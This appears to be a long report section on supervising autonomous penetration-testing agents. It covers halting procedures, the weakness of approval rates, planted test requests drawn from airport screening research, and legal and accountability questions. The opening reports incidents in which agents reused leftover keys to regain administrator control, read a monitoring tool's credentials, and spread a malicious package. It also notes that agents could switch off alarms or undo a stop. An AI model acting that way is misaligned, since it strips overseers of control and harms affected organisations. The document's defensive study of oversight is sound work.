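On 19 July, agents at OpenAI found key material and code that earlier agents, based on a different model, had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator control. Ending every run on 13 July, when the attack on Hugging Face finished, wouldn't have prevented this. The responders would have had to find the files or replace the key.

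The firm running the forty agents therefore needs a record of what each agent creates, kept somewhere the agents can't change it. The firm should also keep the means of stopping the agents out of their reach. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these against the tool, but an agent with the right credentials might be able to switch off an alarm or undo a stop.

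### Pausing, isolating and undoing

Pausing means that the harness stops passing on the agent's commands. It can take effect within seconds, and the supervisor can easily let the agent continue because its record is intact. But a pause does not stop programs already running on other machines.

Isolating a machine cuts its network connections. This stops a leftover program from receiving commands or sending out data even if nobody has found it yet, so isolation suits the period when the supervisor knows which machine is affected but not what the agent did there. However, isolation can take a working server away from the business and keep investigators from seeing what is happening on the machine. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), the first version of the defensive agent's blocking action also cut off the machine's security alerts,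 so the defender could no longer see any activity on it. An isolated machine should keep one protected connection to the monitoring system.

Undoing means reversing the agent's changes by deleting accounts, restoring settings and rebuilding servers. It is usually the slowest step. The agent created an administrator account on 19 July, and OpenAI's responders deleted it about eight hours later, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs. Some effects can't be undone. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a malicious software package was publicly available for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, and the model had obtained a security company's credentials. The company can replace the credentials, but removing the package didn't reverse what the model had already done with them.

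It usually makes sense to pause the agent first, then isolate it, save the evidence, and only then undo its changes, since deleting an account or rebuilding a server can destroy the record of how the agent used it. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* recommends settling this procedure before a run starts, including who is responsible for what when a lab and an outside company share the work.

Each of these steps may need a different person. In the forty-agent test, the supervisor can pause an agent, but only the client can isolate its server, and only the supplier can reset a password stolen from its machine. AISI similarly needed GitHub's help to remove what its agents had left there, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation when it published its account. The testing firm should therefore collect emergency contacts for the client and its main suppliers before the test, and check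 that somebody answers at night.

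## Testing whether oversight is substantive and who answers for it

A testing firm can check its emergency contacts by calling them at night. It is harder to find out whether its supervisor would stop a bad action, and the approval rate, the easiest figure to collect, helps very little.

### Why an approval rate proves little

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Suppose the supervisor of the forty agents also approves 97% of requests, and that 3% of requests are bad. Out of 1,000 requests, the supervisor would refuse 30, which could be exactly the 30 bad ones. But a supervisor who refused 30 at random would have the same approval rate and would stop only about one bad request.

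If p is the base rate, c the catch rate, and f the wrongful refusal rate (the false alarm rate of signal detection theory), then

approval rate = 1 − [p × c + (1 − p) × f]

An approval rate is one number and the formula has three unknowns, so very different supervisors can produce the same figure. All of these have an approval rate of 97%:

| Requests that are bad | Catch rate | Wrongful refusal rate | Bad requests approved per 1,000 |
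|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 3% | 50% | 1.5% | 15 |
| 3% | 3% | 3% | 29 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2.9% | 0 |
| 10% | 30% | 0% | 70 |

Setting a target would make things worse. A firm that told its supervisors to refuse at least 3% of requests would get its 3%.

### Better measures

Firms should consider the catch rate and the wrongful refusal rate together, because a supervisor who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%. They should also calculate both rates separately for each kind of action. A supervisor who catches all of 80 bad deletions and 10 of 20 bad logins to suppliers' machines has an overall catch rate of 90%, even though half of the bad logins got through.

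For a supervisor on the loop, the time it takes to notice a problem and halt the agent also matters. The median time can be misleading. If nine drills take five minutes each and a tenth takes two hours, the median is five minutes. But an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 720 actions during the two-hour drill, compared with 270 during the other nine combined.

The most direct way to test whether oversight is substantive is to compare outcomes with and without the supervisor. A supervisor who stops 60 of 100 bad actions may change little if a network filter would have blocked 50 of those 60 anyway, or if the agent reaches the same machine by another route. A firm could run the same operation many times on a replica of the client's network, assign a supervisor to a random half of the runs, and compare the number of harmful results in each half. If agents did damage in 10% of unsupervised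 runs and supervision halved that, the firm would need about 430 runs with a supervisor and 430 without to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

An easier check is to run each request the supervisor refused through the firm's other controls and see which of them would have blocked it. This shows how much the supervisor duplicates those controls, but it can't show what the agent would have tried next.

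### False bombs in real luggage

In live work, even the catch rate is hard to measure, because harmful requests are rare and nobody may ever learn about the ones the supervisor approves. The problem is more extreme in airport screening, because almost no passenger carries a bomb.

Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. Airports typically add these images to 1 to 4% of bags, to measure performance and to give screeners practice and feedback that real threats almost never provide.

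In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to get real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item in a covert test.

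But screeners caught 79% of the real items and a larger share of the planted images. Planted cases are therefore reasonably good for comparing people with each other or with themselves over time, but they overstate how many real threats people would catch.

Comparing individuals takes many cases. It took about 100 planted images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. If a score can affect someone's job, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. The number of images needed rose over the four years because more screeners were catching nearly everything, which made them harder to tell apart. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images.

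These scores also leave out false alarms. The airport's system kept only a total count of the real bags that screeners rejected, many of which just contained too much liquid. A screener who rejected many harmless bags could therefore get a high score while causing long queues. Systems that show prepared pictures of whole bags can include harmless ones, so they can measure both missed threats and false alarms.

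### Why planted cases can be too easy

Some planted images look fake. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) shows an example in which a laptop, watch and belt lie straight in a tray while the bomb lies at an angle. About one image in six had a flaw of this kind. In a test with 83 professional screeners, such flaws made threats slightly easier to catch. The researchers estimate that removing them would have raised the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%.

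The choice of bag made a bigger difference. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of uncluttered bags, which a terrorist would presumably avoid, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower.

Planted agent requests could go wrong in the same ways. A request to log in to the payroll system is easy to plant because the violation is visible in the request itself. A login that uses a password taken from a supplier's machine is much harder to fake. The record has to show that the agent visited that machine earlier and copied a file from it, and the login has to make sense as the agent's next step. Without that history, a careful supervisor will spot the test, just as a screener spots the crooked bomb. If a firm plants only payroll logins to avoid this work, it won't learn whether its supervisors would catch an agent using a stolen password.

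Testers also can't plant violations they haven't thought of. The incidents of July 2026 include some less obvious ones they could use, such as an agent creating a false identity or leaving instructions for later agents.

### What planting does to the supervisor

Planted cases can also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. Only one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers added 50 trials in which Ts were common and the students learned the right answer afterwards, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, although there is little doubt about whether a letter is a T.

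The benefit was narrow. In a second experiment, people looked for a T or an O, and their improvement on each letter depended on how often the researchers planted it. Eye tracking suggested that people started looking towards shapes similar to the planted letter, without inspecting more of the display. If this carries over to reading commands, a supervisor who keeps getting planted supplier logins will get better at spotting those, but probably not at noticing that an agent is about to delete a backup. Firms should therefore vary what they plant.

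Becker and colleagues also list remedies that failed in earlier experiments, including a forced delay before people could answer. This is another reason to doubt that keeping an "allow" button inactive for ten seconds would help much.

Buser and colleagues warn that airport screeners who meet threats only as planted images may assume that a bag is safe once the screen shows that nothing was planted. The message "this was not a test" should alarm a supervisor of hacking agents, because it means that a real agent has made a suspicious request, but the supervisor could easily take it to mean "you were wrong". A better message would be that the request is real and needs investigation.

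If 3% of the 75 requests an hour were planted, the supervisor would see about two planted requests an hour. With one harmful request in 1,000, that is roughly thirty tests for every real violation. After a few weeks, the supervisor might correctly refuse a real violation but assume it was another test and let the agent carry on with other work. Occasional full drills would help. The firm could tell one agent to connect to a decoy machine that the firm owns but that is outside the agent's scope, and time how long people take to notice and halt the agent. This is closer to the airport's covert tests, and it also works for supervisors on the loop, who get no requests.

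Planted requests have to be harmless whatever the supervisor decides, as they were in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. A firm should also plant some requests that look odd but are within scope, to measure how often the supervisor wrongly refuses.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a supervisor catches every planted case. How low is their miss rate likely to be? If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all of n cases is

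(1 − m)ⁿ

The usual approach is to find the miss rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so

m ≈ 3 / n

If a supervisor catches all n cases in a test, their miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Catching 60 out of 60 therefore supports a claim that the miss rate is under 5%. A supervisor who missed 5% of cases would get a perfect score only about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

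| Planted cases, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

At two or so planted requests an hour, 60 cases take about 27 hours of supervision. If the supervisor misses one, the firm needs 93 cases to support the same claim, and if they miss two, it needs 124. The firm has to fix the number of cases in advance, because if it keeps planting requests until the supervisor catches 60 in a row, almost anybody will eventually pass.

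The rule also assumes that the cases are a fair sample of what the claim covers. Sixty variations on a payroll login support a claim only about payroll logins, and sixty cases from the first hour of a shift are not evidence about the sixth hour. If six supervisors catch ten cases each, the result supports a claim about the group's average, but any one of them could be missing a quarter of such cases.

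Even a well-designed set of 60 cases only bounds the miss rate for planted cases. The airport results suggest that the rate for real cases will be higher, but nobody has yet measured the difference for people who supervise hacking agents.

### What European law requires

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It requires makers of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. In the summary by Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, interpret the system's output, override or disregard that output, and intervene. Article 14 also names automation bias, and overseers are expected to remain aware of it.

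Making overseers aware of automation bias probably won't achieve much, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require planted test cases. Mitchell and colleagues criticize such rules more broadly for describing what overseers must be able to do with little attention to whether they realistically can.

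Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted that July, postponed it. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

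Even then, most hacking agents will fall outside Article 14. Annex III doesn't list penetration testing. It covers AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, but the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, exclude components meant solely for cybersecurity. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A defensive agent that also controlled safety equipment at a power station might fall under Article 14, but the forty agents in the penetration test wouldn't.

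### Military rules and allied guidance

Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The Modern War Institute article discusses autonomous cyber tools alongside armed drones and cites the directive as existing US policy, so readers could think the directive covers both.

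The law of war still applies to military hacking. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) point out that its main principles, such as sparing civilians and keeping harm proportionate, rely on human reasoning, so it is unclear how anyone would ensure that an unsupervised agent complies. They also cite research suggesting that compliance doesn't always require a person in the loop, and note that agents may avoid mistakes people make under stress. In their view, recent US executive orders have encouraged the use of AI in cybersecurity without producing new policies, laws or authorities for its use in cyber operations.

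Among allied governments, the UK comes closest to asking for substantive oversight. Its NCSC calls for named people, real-time monitoring and an immediate halt in riskier uses, but this is interim advice, not law, and it covers AI agents in general. The Modern War Institute reports that the Five Eyes cyber agencies (those of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have jointly warned that advanced models will fundamentally reshape cyber operations within months.

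International frameworks are even vaguer. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, compared principles from the G7, the OECD and the United Nations and found that all set out values such as transparency and responsibility, but none explains how to apply them when a defensive system acts in milliseconds. The G7 and OECD texts assume that a person is there to review the decision.

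### Army Cyber Command's position

Without a binding rule for cyber agents, military units have to work out their own practice. US Army Cyber Command uses AI to run, defend and attack networks. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said at a conference in October 2026, "All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop". Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports that staff watch agents perform routine tasks, and that a governance board then decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised.

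Deciding task by task makes sense because a supervisor's oversight can be substantive for one kind of action and nominal for another. But "human-in-the-loop" may mean something looser here than agents waiting for approval. Ceder says each team of agents checked in with its human team daily. If agents act between check-ins, the humans are on the loop or reviewing work after the fact.

Eubank also said that an agent could complete in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Six months is about 130 working days, so even if checking the work took only a tenth as long as doing it by hand, one officer would need 13 days to review two days of the agent's work. The command could save time by checking only a sample, but then the board would need to know how many mistakes a sample misses. Ceder doesn't report what evidence the board uses. Catch rates from planted cases, measured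 separately for each task, would be good evidence to start with.

### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose one of the forty agents logs in to a supplier's machine after the supervisor approves the request, and the supplier complains. The supervisor is the easiest person to blame because their name is on the approval.

The essay in The Cipher Brief describes a military tradition of holding the operator responsible. When a rifle round hits the wrong target, investigators question the shooter, not the manufacturer. When a guided bomb hits the wrong building, they look at the people who marked the target and their commanders. This gives people who can do harm a reason to take care and ensures that someone is always accountable. A supervisor who knew nobody would ask about their approvals might read requests even less carefully.

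The tradition makes sense because the shooter is in control. The Cipher Brief essay argues that it stops making sense when a person approves decisions at a speed and volume they can't evaluate. Investigators can name that person as the decision-maker, but holding them solely responsible isn't coherent. More of the responsibility then falls on the developers and testers, the commanders who set the system's authority, and the policymakers who approved its use. For Microsoft's digital escorts, much of it would fall on whoever designed the programme.

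Commanders can be in the same position as the escorts. According to the Modern War Institute article, if an autonomous system finishes acting before anyone can intervene, the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". The article's remedy is a check outside the AI model that aborts a high-stakes action unless a person authorises it in time. This ensures that somebody decides, but not that they understand the decision. If that person approves by reflex, the commander is no better informed than before and is easier to blame.

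In some settings, people have no time to authorise an action. Yazdinejad and colleagues give the example of an electricity network that has to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds. People can decide only in advance, so the authors move accountability from the moment of action to the design of the system and its preset limits. They acknowledge a serious difficulty, which is that responsibility then spreads across designers, vendors, operators and owners, and a regulator may be unable to find any one person who decided to cut off the substation.

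Holding "those who set the limits" responsible therefore works only if particular people have signed for particular limits, as in a grant with a named approver. It also shouldn't excuse a supervisor who had every chance to stop the login. The conditions for substantive oversight offer a way to divide the responsibility, by asking what the supervisor lacked and who could have provided it:

| What the supervisor lacked | What happened | Who should mainly answer |
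|---|---|---|
| Information | The screen didn't show that the machine belonged to a supplier | Whoever chose the display, or the client if it never identified the supplier's machines |
| Time | The request was one of forty that arrived together | The manager who gave one person forty agents |
| Skill | The supervisor couldn't tell what the command would do | The manager who assigned or trained them |
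| Power | Only an absent manager could halt the test | Whoever withheld the authority to stop it |
| None of these | The supervisor approved the request without reading it | The supervisor |

In the first four cases, the supervisor also has a duty to speak up. A supervisor who knows they can't keep up and says nothing shares the blame, though much less of it if their employer punishes people for saying so.

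Planted test cases can provide evidence in such disputes. If supervisors at this firm usually catch 95% of planted supplier logins under the same workload, the supervisor had a fair chance, and the miss may have been either carelessness or one of the 5% that even good supervisors let through. If they usually catch 20%, most supervisors would have approved the login, and disciplining one person won't prevent the next case. A manager who has seen the 20% figure and keeps the agents running has accepted the risk on the firm's behalf.

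The scores are weaker grounds for punishing individuals. If they were as reliable as the scores used at airports, a firm would need about 214 planted cases per person before letting the results affect anyone's job. At a little over two cases an hour, that would take about 95 hours of supervision.

This use of test results gives managers a reason not to test, because they can then claim not to have known the catch rate. Clients can remove that excuse by asking for the results before they authorise a test. Whoever signs the limits should also sign that they have seen recent catch rates and stopping times, measured for the same kinds of action and number of agents per supervisor.
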